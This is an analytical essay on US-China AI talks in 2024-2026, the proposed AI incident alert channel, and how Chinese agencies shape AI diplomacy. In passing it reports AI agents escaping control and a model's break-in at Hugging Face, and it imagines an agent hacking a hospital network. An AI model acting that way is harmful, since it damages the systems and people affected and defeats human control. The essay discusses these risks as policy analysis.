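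In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, the Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to that understanding.

The Geneva channel did not survive the change of president in Washington. Asia Society mainly blames the fact that generalist diplomats and security officials ran it, rather than institutions with technical skill and authority over AI models. A simpler explanation is that the incoming administration replaced the Americans who had run the channel and cared less about AI safety than they had, so it might have ended even if engineers had staffed it.

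### From trade talks to AI talks

The two governments agreed to try AI talks again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had not issued its own statement when Asia Society wrote about the dialogue. Few details were public even in July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Worry about AI had grown in both countries since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks.

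Chow also reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued for the talks because they would show Washington how China was progressing and where it was vulnerable, which the United States would need to know to exploit those vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official who read this would have good reason not to send the best technical experts.

The new dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, which Trump had assigned to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also had a long-standing interest in AI. Sheehan writes that Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, was reportedly involved in talks with Bessent to set up the dialogue before the Beijing summit. China's finance ministry has little to do with AI policy, but it is the Treasury's usual counterpart.

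On 20 September 2026, He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject China most wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed they had covered AI.

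In a television interview covered by the Hong Kong Economic Journal in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), Bessent said he wanted the two sides to share an understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. He blamed OpenAI's management for its model's break-in at Hugging Face and said AI laboratories could slow down at any time.

Chinese accounts gave AI much less space. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which reprints Xinhua's readout, mentions it in one line at the end of a report about trade. MOFCOM then described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A fuller Chinese version from CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), adds that He Lifeng and Bessent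 took part as their countries' leads. MOFCOM always reports on these trade rounds, so its announcement does not show that it controls what China says about AI.

### One dialogue, two names

Xi visited Washington a few days later. By the end of the visit the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two presidents agreed to the incident channel less than a week after the United States proposed it in New York.

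The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). Chinese officials kept using "artificial intelligence". The name itself hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with other agreements that only one government has described.

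Although He Lifeng led the talks, the MFA continued to comment on them. On 28 September a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether a dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that China was willing to keep talking to the Americans but wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

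Bessent's aims were narrower. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same officials could pursue both agendas, but global rules would take years to negotiate, while the two governments could in theory start exchanging alerts within weeks.

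### Did the November round take place?

It is not clear that officials held another round of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again there in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. But neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's remarks the next day mentioned a separate round of the dialogue, its participants or any progress on the channel.

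On 24 November, the caption on an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* by Gilad Abiri (2026), still described the next round as set for that month. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the round, or the round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural occasion for a delayed round.

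What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen is also uncertain:

- Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
- Trump told NBC that they had thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
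- Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This account comes from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

Bessent's version would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese readout does not specifically mention military AI. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version privately, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment. Chinese diplomats already call for human control of "relevant" weapon systems, and nobody has defined a "major" military action, so China could probably accept Bessent's wording without changing its plans much.

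Xi heads the Central Military Commission, so he is also the only person in these talks who could make the Chinese armed forces keep such a promise.

### Who would answer an alert?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. To see why this matters, suppose that an American company's AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. Several things would have to happen:

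1. The company notices and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. They contact the Chinese office responsible for the channel.
4. That office finds someone who can reach the hospital and contain the attack.

The last step would probably fall to the police or to CNCERT, the emergency response centre under the CAC. If MOFCOM or He Lifeng's staff received the alert, they would have to pass it to an agency outside their chain of command. That could take hours, while an agent can do a lot of damage in minutes. A direct line between CNCERT and an American counterpart would be faster, but each side would need to trust the other's cyber specialists. The NDRC may also want a role, since one of its officials called in early November for governments to warn each other of vulnerabilities.

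Even a well-staffed channel is useful only if governments are willing to use it. A country that reports an attack by one of its own models gives the other country evidence against itself. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said people were already using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether an honest warning would bring help or new sanctions.

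### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society attributes the weakness of these talks to an "expertise-authority gap". It argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people who can decide what happens to them. It calls the result "a channel rather than a process" because, although leaders may agree to cooperate, nobody below them can settle what to measure, set a threshold and make both governments follow it.

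The American evidence for this is fairly strong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it evaluate their models. But it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its test results. The Treasury, which leads the talks, is close to the president but has a small staff and no history of working on AI.

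The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the U.S. Energy Department, also has some expertise. Since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. Asia Society therefore suggests that nuclear and biological risks might be easier to start technical exchanges on than cyberattacks, where each government suspects the other. So far the two governments have mostly talked about cyber incidents.

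The argument applies less well to China. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models but cannot order a company to do anything. The CAC has testing experience and can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but it lacks practice in testing for dangerous abilities because most of its compulsory checks concern content. China's gap is therefore partly in the CAC's own work, and training or new standards could narrow it without giving any agency more power.

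The two delegations give a rough way to test the argument.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's lead | Head of an MFA department | Vice premier and Politburo member |
| Other known Chinese participants | MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Li Chenggang, trade negotiator |
| US lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury Secretary |
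| Other known US participants | Commerce Department, according to Sheehan's recollection | US Trade Representative |
| Result | Exchange of views | Plan for an incident channel, which the presidents approved that week |

China brought almost every civilian agency that writes AI rules to the Geneva talks. This fits poorly with Asia Society's view that generalists were the problem, at least on the Chinese side, although it is not known whether the agencies sent people who understood testing. The delegation clearly lacked rank, because the head of an MFA department could not commit the CAC or MIIT to anything new.

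At the New York meeting, by contrast, He Lifeng and Bessent were senior enough to agree on something quickly, but nobody named in the accounts works mainly on AI. They agreed to an alert channel and left open what should trigger an alert, which is roughly what one would expect from the argument. However, the accounts name only the most senior people, and the lower-level teams that continued into the next day may have included technical staff.

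The better result in New York has other possible explanations. The presidents were about to meet and wanted something to announce, and the year's cyber incidents had made the danger easier to see. Two meetings are too few to separate these causes from the choice of delegates.

He Lifeng's authority is also limited, because the CAC, MIIT and the intelligence services answer to other leaders. He Lifeng can ask those leaders for help or take a dispute to Xi, but he cannot order the CAC to share its test methods with Americans.

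Some gap of this kind is normal. Ministers who negotiate treaties on fish stocks or nuclear weapons rarely understand the science, so they bring advisers who do. The gap becomes a serious obstacle only if the advisers are absent or ignored. The next delegation list should therefore be more informative than the last two. Asia Society was watching for Zeng Yi, the AI researcher who heads Beijing's safety institute. His presence would be a good sign, and an official from CNCERT or CAICT would be an equally good one.

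### Does the choice of lead matter?

In three cases, China seems to have chosen its lead for AI talks to match the other side's. Once it was clear that Bessent would lead for the United States, Sheehan considered He Lifeng the most logical counterpart, because the two already negotiated with each other on trade. In 2024, the State Department had helped lead the American side, and the MFA led China's. China sent the MFA again in 2025, when Britain's Foreign Office co-chaired AI talks. If the State Department took over from the Treasury, the MFA would probably return as China's lead.

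The lead still affects which subjects get serious attention. Sheehan matched possible topics to Chinese agencies before the New York talks, and his list shows how much the right counterpart depends on the agenda:

- **Compulsory testing and standards:** the CAC, perhaps as head of a working group but not of the whole delegation.
- **AI policy in general:** the NDRC, which could also lead the delegation because of its coordinating role and its ties to He Lifeng.
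- **The long-term direction of the science:** MOST.
- **Industrial uses and their standards:** MIIT.
- **Global governance:** the MFA, together with the Party's foreign affairs commission.

The trade track has practical advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent's teams had reached their eighth round of economic consultations by September, so AI was added to an existing schedule. Economic officials are also well placed to discuss testing rules that would delay a product and cost companies money. Those commercial effects were the main reason Asia Society doubted that an arms control framework would suit such questions.

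The trade track's main disadvantage is that AI safety has to be discussed alongside tariffs and chips. Greer's decision to exclude export controls kept AI safety from being traded for concessions, but it also removed the subject that gave China the most reason to take part. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its chip controls again, this time also restricting Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. The presidents still discussed AI, so the dispute has not yet stopped the talks, but it may have made Chinese officials less willing to share anything useful.

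Military AI is harder to handle on the trade track because neither finance nor trade officials have a mandate to discuss weapons. The MFA's arms control department has experience with the subject, and Sheehan thought it would be a better lead than the North American department had been in 2024. But it knows little about commercial models and has no power to regulate them.

Testing before release may be the hardest subject to fit into the talks. Abiri argues in Caixin that the next topic worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. In China, the CAC is mainly responsible for that question, but it does not appear in any published account of the 2026 talks. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers have also argued that they need access to a model to assess its safety properly. In Washington, this can sound like a request for American technology. Chinese officials,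 meanwhile, see the close ties between American laboratories and the US government as a sign that those companies are becoming part of the US national security system.

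## Do documents from different agencies say different things?

They do, but texts from a single agency can differ almost as much. If China's agencies have separate agendas for AI, some trace of them should appear in what they publish. Six official texts from 2023 to 2026 offer a small test. In order of publication, they and their issuers are:

- Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023: Xi Jinping announced it, and the CAC and the MFA both published it.
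- AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, September 2024: the MFA.
- Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025: WAIC, which several ministries and Shanghai host together.
- AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025: TC260 and CNCERT, under CAC guidance.
- AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, September 2025: Premier Li Qiang presented it, and the MFA published it.
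- Agreement establishing WAICO, July 2026: 29 governments signed it, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China.

Only the capacity-building plan and the framework can be traced fairly clearly to a single agency, and other bodies may have contributed to the plan. The framework is the only one of the six documents written mainly for Chinese readers. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of AI positions includes the first three texts and the AI Plus initiative but not the framework, although the ministry's AI coordinator cites TC260's work abroad.

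### The Action Plan of July 2025

WAIC published the Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day Li Qiang proposed WAICO, and the proposal drew attention away from it. The plan is the broadest of the diplomatic texts. The English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has thirteen points:

- Points 1 to 5 promote AI itself, through joint research, use in industry and farming, clean power and data centres, and open-source communities.
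- Points 6 to 9 cover data, energy and water use, technical standards, and the use of AI in public services.
- Point 10 is about safety.
- Points 11 to 13 support the UN's work on AI, help for developing countries, and exchanges among companies and think tanks.

Under point 10, governments would assess risks promptly, sort AI systems into categories and tiers, and build a system for testing them. They would also share information about threats, prepare emergency responses and make AI services traceable. The plan hardly specifies what could go wrong apart from "misuse and abuse", and it doesn't specify who would run the tests.

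One of its most practical safety ideas, in point 12 on capacity-building, is for leading AI countries to help set up platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments. A developer whose model had passed a test in China might then avoid a second test in, say, Indonesia. This would save poorer governments the cost of building their own laboratories and make Chinese models easier to export. The same point proposes events to match AI suppliers with buyers, and a year later such matching became one of WAICO's three priorities.

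The plan appears to reflect the concerns of several agencies. It supports standards work through the ITU, where MIIT represents China, and warns against "redundant investment and resource waste", a frequent complaint of the NDRC. It also calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, which would suit the CAC, and treats the UN as the main channel, as the MFA does. Joint drafting would explain this mixture, but no drafting record is public.

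*AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025), a blog post that reprints both this plan and the 2024 capacity-building plan, treats the 2025 plan as an outgrowth of the earlier one. It describes the 2025 plan as the work of officials who want the state to coordinate markets, and contrasts it with the more commercial AI Action Plan that the United States published the same month. This description fits the passages in which public bodies lead in adopting AI, but it fits less well with point 13, which encourages companies from different countries to talk directly about ethics and safety.

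### Seven themes in six texts

In the table below, "yes" means a text names the theme directly, and "partly" means it contains related wording. The entries for the framework and the WAICO agreement are based on published quotations and summaries, so "not in summaries" is a weaker finding than "no".

| Theme | Initiative, 2023 | Capacity-building plan, 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | AI Plus abroad, September 2025 | WAICO agreement, 2026 |
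|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Partly: "always remains under human control" | Partly: "controllability" | Partly: "controllability" | Yes: "circuit breakers and one-click control" | No | Not in summaries |
| Weapons misuse | Partly: misuse "by terrorists" | No | No | Yes: "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" | No | Not in summaries |
| Testing before release | Partly: testing "based on AI risk levels" | Partly: sharing of testing practice | Partly: "risk testing and evaluation system" | Partly: guidance for each stage of development and use | No | Not in summaries |
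| Capacity-building | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in summaries | Yes: "talents cultivation" | Yes |
| Open-source models | Yes, in favour | Yes, in favour | Yes, in favour | Yes, as a risk: "malicious models" | No | Yes, in favour |
| State sovereignty | Yes: "national sovereignty" | Yes: "sovereign equality" | Yes: "respecting national sovereignty" | Not in summaries | No | Partly: follows the UN Charter's purposes |
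| Opposition to technology restrictions | Yes: "unilateral coercive measures" | No | Partly: "reduce and remove technology barriers" | Not in summaries | Partly: keep supply chains "stable" | Partly: "non-discriminatory environment" |

The clearest difference is between the first two rows. Only the framework treats AI escaping human control as a specific danger and proposes a remedy. Sheehan and Singer note that a new appendix puts human control first among its principles, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also warns that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems that look up documents as they answer. The Global AI Governance Initiative mentions terrorists only in a general sentence about misuse.

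A keyword search would have missed some of this. In the framework's weapons passage, "loss of control" refers to dangerous knowledge getting out. "Controllability" is a stock term that may mean little more than that someone should be in charge. MOST's expert committee used it in its 2019 principles, years before Chinese documents discussed models that resist being shut down.

The Action Plan and the framework also differ on open source, though less than it first appears. In July 2025 the Action Plan promoted open-source communities as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to adopt. Seven weeks later the framework warned that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". But the Action Plan also asks for safety guidelines and limits the free flow of resources to "non-sensitive" technology, and the framework offers only a weak remedy for the risks of open models.

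The six texts are most alike on testing, where all of them are weak. None requires developers to pass a test before releasing a model. SESEC describes the framework's guidance as covering the whole life of an AI system, but the framework is not binding. The CAC's domestic chatbot rules do require an assessment before release, but they mostly concern content, and China has not proposed them as an international rule.

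The blanks in the framework's column may be misleading. Summaries of the framework do not mention opposition to foreign technology restrictions, but they do mention supply-chain security, and version 3.0 explicitly lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk. The framework's publisher also showed some interest in developing countries. In the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, an official from CNCERT hoped that the framework would help spread the benefits of AI worldwide. Comparing more texts would probably reduce some of the apparent division between a safety agency and a development agency.

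Six texts are a very small sample. Only the framework comes from the CAC's technical side, and none comes clearly from the NDRC, MIIT or MOST. The framework is also the only technical guide, with nearly thirty risks and, by Geopolitechs' count, more than thirty safety measures. It may therefore differ from the other texts because of who wrote it or because of the kind of document it is, and the table cannot show which. Some of the marks are matters of judgement, and another reader might change a few of the "partly" cells.

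The documents in the table published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) also differ from each other. The 2023 initiative and the AI Plus initiative have different marks in six of the seven rows. But the ministry may not have drafted either of them, so the difference could still come from other agencies.

### Do similar documents differ by agency?

It is fairer to compare the three available plans that different agencies wrote for the same kind of foreign reader. Safety is one of five goals in the MFA's 2024 capacity-building plan, one of thirteen points in WAIC's 2025 Action Plan, and one of eight actions in the international plan that the NDRC and other departments released in July 2026. None of the three plans discusses AI systems that escape human control.

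The wording is similar too. The MFA's plan offers to build "open-source and inclusive AI communities", the 2025 plan asks for "cross-border open-source communities", and the NDRC's plan encourages countries to build international ones together, according to China Daily. Both the MFA and the NDRC want to remove racism from AI systems. The NDRC's safety proposals closely follow point 10 of the 2025 plan. The NDRC may have reused text that other agencies had already cleared.

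Which agency writes a plan seems to affect the help it offers more than the dangers it describes. The MFA promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. The NDRC offered affordable computing services and industrial partnerships, including for AI agents. Each offer roughly matches what the agency can arrange, since diplomats can organise workshops more easily than they can supply computing.

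The contrast between the CAC's framework and the MFA's texts also appears within MIIT's own network. CAICT, MIIT's testing institute, cited fears of an AI takeover in 2024, while Xinhua's account of MIIT's 2026 ethics plan for foreign governments mentions no such danger. CAICT does not speak for the whole ministry, and two documents prove little, but they suggest that technical writers name severe risks more readily than people drafting an offer to other governments.

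Documents also differ because they were written at different times. TC260 has published three versions of the same framework, which show how positions changed while the agency and type of document stayed the same. Between 2024 and 2026, loss of control went from a remote possibility to the subject of one of the framework's five governing principles. Differences between the 2023 initiative and the 2025 framework may therefore partly reflect two years of progress in AI and changing official opinion. The AI Plus initiative avoids this problem because it came out only eight days after Framework 2.0, but it was a development proposal for a development meeting, so its purpose could also explain how it differs from the framework.

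The WAICO agreement has no close equivalent. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law, quotes its four purposes: putting people first in AI, expanding cooperation, narrowing the AI divide and addressing risks collectively. The founding members had to accept the text, so its omission of specific dangers cannot be attributed to the MFA alone. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, argues that WAICO presents safety and governance as giving AI capabilities to states that lack them. On that view, a country could contribute to safety by opening a training centre, without anyone having to test a model.

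### Does the same agency change its message?

The MFA's message varied within a single event. China announced its capacity-building plan at the UN on 25 September 2024, according to Geopolitechs. The plan contains no direct complaint about technology restrictions. But when Wang Yi introduced it in his speech *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), he urged countries not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate" and said that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony. He also said China was making sure that AI is "always under human control", a stronger phrase than anything in the plan.

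If the table had used the speech instead of the plan, the MFA's 2024 mark for technology restrictions would have been "yes" instead of "no", even though both documents came from the same agency on the same day and covered the same general subject. A likely reason is that the plan was an offer that other governments could join, while China could also use the speech to press its grievances.

Chinese diplomats can be even blunter with a friendly audience. In October 2025 Luo Shixiong, China's consul general in Yekaterinburg, wrote in the Russian media that some Western countries were pursuing "technological hegemony" and building a "moat" around their technology. Yaqiu Wang cites the article in a comparison of Chinese statements on AI. China's joint statement with France in May 2024 instead stressed inclusive access and respect for different languages and cultures.

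China has emphasized different issues with the United States on different occasions. In Geneva in 2024, it focused on American restrictions. When Wang Yi met American visitors in October 2026, he focused on globally applicable rules. Public accounts of the two conversations hardly mention capacity-building, which dominates China's statements at the UN. Both countries have advanced AI industries, so it would be an unlikely main topic between them.

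Some parts of China's message stay the same for every audience. The MFA names the UN as the main channel for global governance even when reporters ask about talks with Washington. Yaqiu Wang finds that sovereignty and cooperation between states recur across Chinese plans and joint statements, while freedom of expression and access to information are generally missing. Her examples are illustrative, not a random sample, but an emphasis shared by so many documents is hard to attribute to one ministry.

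The CAC also adjusts its message for different audiences. SESEC reports that Gao Lin, the CAC official responsible for coordinating cybersecurity, spoke about the Global AI Governance Initiative at a TC260 standards meeting in early November 2023. Gao presented the initiative to the people who write China's standards as a guide for their work and asked them to promote it at major events. At the press briefing later that month, he used the same text to criticise barriers to China's AI development.

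The CAC's framework of September 2026 warned of the risks of open source, while the agency's Wuzhen conference seven weeks later mostly promoted the benefits. The conference also released a report on frontier AI risks, so the agency is evidently willing to discuss severe risks with foreigners at suitable events.

Translation can create further differences. TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI are usually called "security" requirements in English, but CSET's translation of the later national standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), uses "safety". Both Chinese titles use *anquan*, which can mean either. Someone comparing only the English titles could mistake a translator's word choice for a change in the CAC's priorities.

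On technology restrictions and open source, one agency's message varies about as much as messages differ between agencies, so which agency wrote a document explains little. Authorship may matter more on loss of control and weapons, where no MFA text in the comparison is nearly as detailed as the framework. But the MFA's message has changed there too. In Xi'an in August 2026, its AI coordinator mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure, a more specific danger than any in the ministry's 2024 plan.

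## Do divergent agency priorities explain the gap between safety talk and other goals?

Divergent agency priorities explain only part of the gap. Rivalry between agencies accounts for some of the vagueness and duplication in China's AI diplomacy, and probably for CnAISDA's unusual structure. It explains much less about why China warns of dangerous AI while requiring little of the companies that build it. The top leaders want both growth and safety, and have themselves set much of the balance between the two.

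### Four inconsistencies

China's words and conduct diverge most clearly on four subjects:

- **Loss of control.** At WAIC in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in the translation quoted by MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns on AI risk. But China's binding rules mostly cover content, consumer protection and ethics procedures. None sets a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop.
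- **The UN.** Chinese diplomats call the UN the main channel for governing AI, yet China has founded WAICO outside the UN system.
- **Open models.** TC260 warns that criminals can turn open models to their own ends, while the NDRC and the CAC's Wuzhen summit promote such models to poorer countries.
- **Military AI.** The MFA wants relevant weapons to stay under human control, but one of its own officials has promised to build AI further into the armed forces.

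Some of these inconsistencies are smaller than they look. States often found organisations outside the UN, and WAICO's agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter. An army can adopt more AI and still keep people in charge of it, at least while nobody has defined what being in charge involves. Open models have both benefits and risks. The first inconsistency is the hardest to explain, because one would expect a government that believes AI could escape human control to require some precautions from the companies most likely to cause this.

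### Where the bureaucratic explanation comes from

According to the bureaucratic explanation, these inconsistencies arise from agencies pursuing different goals, not from a choice by leaders. This explanation draws on a long line of research, mostly on subjects other than AI.

Graham Allison, an American political scientist, studied the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in *Essence of Decision* (1971). Scholars had usually treated a government as if it were one person weighing costs and benefits. Allison added two models. In one, government actions come from large organisations following their routines. In the other, they come from bargaining among officials whose views reflect their jobs, which Allison summed up with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". Such bargaining can produce a policy that no participant wanted.

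In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions such as the Three Gorges dam, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that ministries and provinces could not give each other orders, so a project moved forward only as fast as its supporters could build agreement. Lieberthal later popularised the name "fragmented authoritarianism" for this system, in which one party holds all the power but no single body below the very top can do much without the consent of others.

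Andrew Mertha revised the model in a 2009 article, *"Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0"*, after studying disputes over dams in south-western China. Journalists, environmental groups and officials on the margins of a decision had joined the bargaining, and sometimes helped stop a dam. Their counterparts in AI would be Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who helped bring the idea of a safety institute into the Party-state from outside its ministries.

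Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri applied the argument to foreign policy in *Fractured China* (2021). In their account, top leaders mostly issue broad guidelines. Ministries, provinces and state companies then try to influence the guidelines, interpret them to suit themselves, or ignore them. China's actions overseas can therefore contradict one another without anyone in Beijing having planned it.

Chatham House, a London think tank, gave a similar description during the Biden presidency. It said Xi's vague guidance on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, set off a "land rush" among agencies that wanted a share. The leadership lacked the time and expertise to judge every question, so it left many to the ministries.

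### The explanation at its strongest

Applied to AI, the argument is that each agency follows its own mandate. The bodies that write most about severe risks, such as TC260 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do not run industrial policy. MIIT and the NDRC do, and they have targets for adoption but none for safety. The MFA needs votes at the UN, where developing countries want computing power and training more than rules. A binding rule on frontier models would need the consent of several agencies, and any one of them could delay it or ask for vaguer wording.

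The gap could then appear even if Xi sincerely wanted strong safeguards. Asia Society argues that fragmentation explains why political will may fail to produce working cooperation in talks with the United States, but it treats distrust and strategic competition as the more fundamental obstacles.

Two Chinese texts from September 2026 are some of the best evidence that agencies' priorities differ. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risk. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counts six principal risks in it, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, Chen worried most that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability. Cyber threats came second, and he did not mention human extinction.

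The next day TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, with its new emphasis on loss of control. The intelligence minister had put the regime and public order near the top, while TC260, a committee of technical experts, gave much more space to loss of control. The two texts appeared too close together for a change in official opinion to explain the difference. A difference in audience probably doesn't explain it either, since Chinese officials and companies were probably important readers of both. The contrast roughly fits Allison's saying.

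Even so, an essay and a technical guide serve different purposes, and Chen may have covered loss of control among the six risks without mentioning extinction. The two lists are also compatible, since a government can worry about both deepfakes and runaway agents and assign them to different people.

### What critics say about the theory

Stephen Krasner objected to Allison's approach in a 1972 article, *Are Bureaucracies Important?* American presidents choose the heads of their agencies and decide whom to listen to, so an agency's influence often depends on what the president wants. Blaming the bureaucracy can also excuse leaders from responsibility for the results. The objection applies at least as well to China, where Xi has more say over appointments than any American president and faces no independent legislature.

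Much of the model's Chinese evidence comes from economic projects in the 1980s, when ministries and provinces were bargaining over money and construction, so the model may fit a dispute about data centres better than a decision about relations with Washington. Chatham House similarly distinguishes "high politics", such as sovereignty and military action, which the top leaders decide, from lower-ranking subjects such as aid and climate change, on which ministries have more discretion.

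AI has been moving up that ranking. Xi chaired a Politburo session on it in April 2025, opened WAIC in 2026 and discussed it with President Trump in Shenzhen. According to Chatham House, the Politburo settles a subject faster as it becomes more important. Agencies should therefore have less influence over China's general direction in AI now than they did in, say, 2021. Specialists will probably still decide details such as how to test a model for cyberattack skills.

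The theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards. The MFA supported WAICO, and one can say it did so to gain a new organisation to manage. If it had opposed WAICO, one could have said it was protecting the UN, where its diplomats are most needed. Because the theory can explain both outcomes, neither gives it much support, so it needs more specific predictions.

### Three rival explanations

China's leaders may have chosen to combine safety talk with other goals. They may want rapid growth now and fear some of its consequences, but accept the gap between talk and policy because strict rules on frontier models could slow Chinese companies. On this view, the agencies are carrying out different parts of one policy. Singer and colleagues interpret CnAISDA partly this way, as a means of joining global discussions without imposing duties that might hold back Chinese developers.

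The gap may also exist because China fits its messages to its audiences. It talks to developing countries about training and computing power, to safety researchers about catastrophic risk, and to Chinese officials about adoption targets. An essay published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues that governments and companies everywhere do this. According to the essay, American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models serves to present Silicon Valley as both the source of danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics, where its experience with data protection helps, and China calls AI safety a "global public good", which supports its case against leaving the rules to a few countries.

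Finally, official views may have changed as AI did. Most of the current rules date from a time when the worst thing a chatbot was likely to do was produce banned text. AI agents that break into real computer systems are much newer. If officials are warning about recent events that the laws don't yet address, the gap is mostly due to the time it takes to update the laws.

These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations.

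| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies pursue different goals | Positions differ by agency even when the date and audience are the same, and agencies block each other's safety proposals | One agency takes both sides, or the gap survives when leaders step in |
| Leaders want both | Leaders' own texts combine growth and safety, and rules are strict where leaders care most | Leaders try to close the gap and agencies stop them |
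| Messages fit audiences | The same agency changes its emphasis from one audience to another | The gap is just as wide in texts written for one audience |
| Views changed with technology | Agencies become more worried at about the same time, and rules follow later | Warnings grow for years without new binding duties |

### Can the agencies agree on binding rules?

The need for consent has not made other difficult AI rules hard to pass, which is evidence against the idea that it keeps China from regulating frontier models. The generative AI measures came out about eight months after ChatGPT and imposed compulsory checks on an industry that the government badly wanted to grow.

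Content is plainly the CAC's responsibility, whereas frontier safety cuts across all the agencies' work. But the agencies can evidently agree on broad rules that span many fields. Ten of them, led by MIIT, issued the ethics review measures in April 2026, again about eight months after the draft. Those measures do not define dangerous capabilities.

Bargaining between agencies may have removed a duty on frontier models. The generative AI rules changed considerably between the draft and final version, and some participants in TC260's work on agents have argued that early requirements could hold back innovation. But there is no public evidence in either case that one ministry struck out a duty on frontier models that another had proposed. The bureaucratic explanation needs at least one such case. Without one, the simpler reading is that no senior official has yet demanded the duty.

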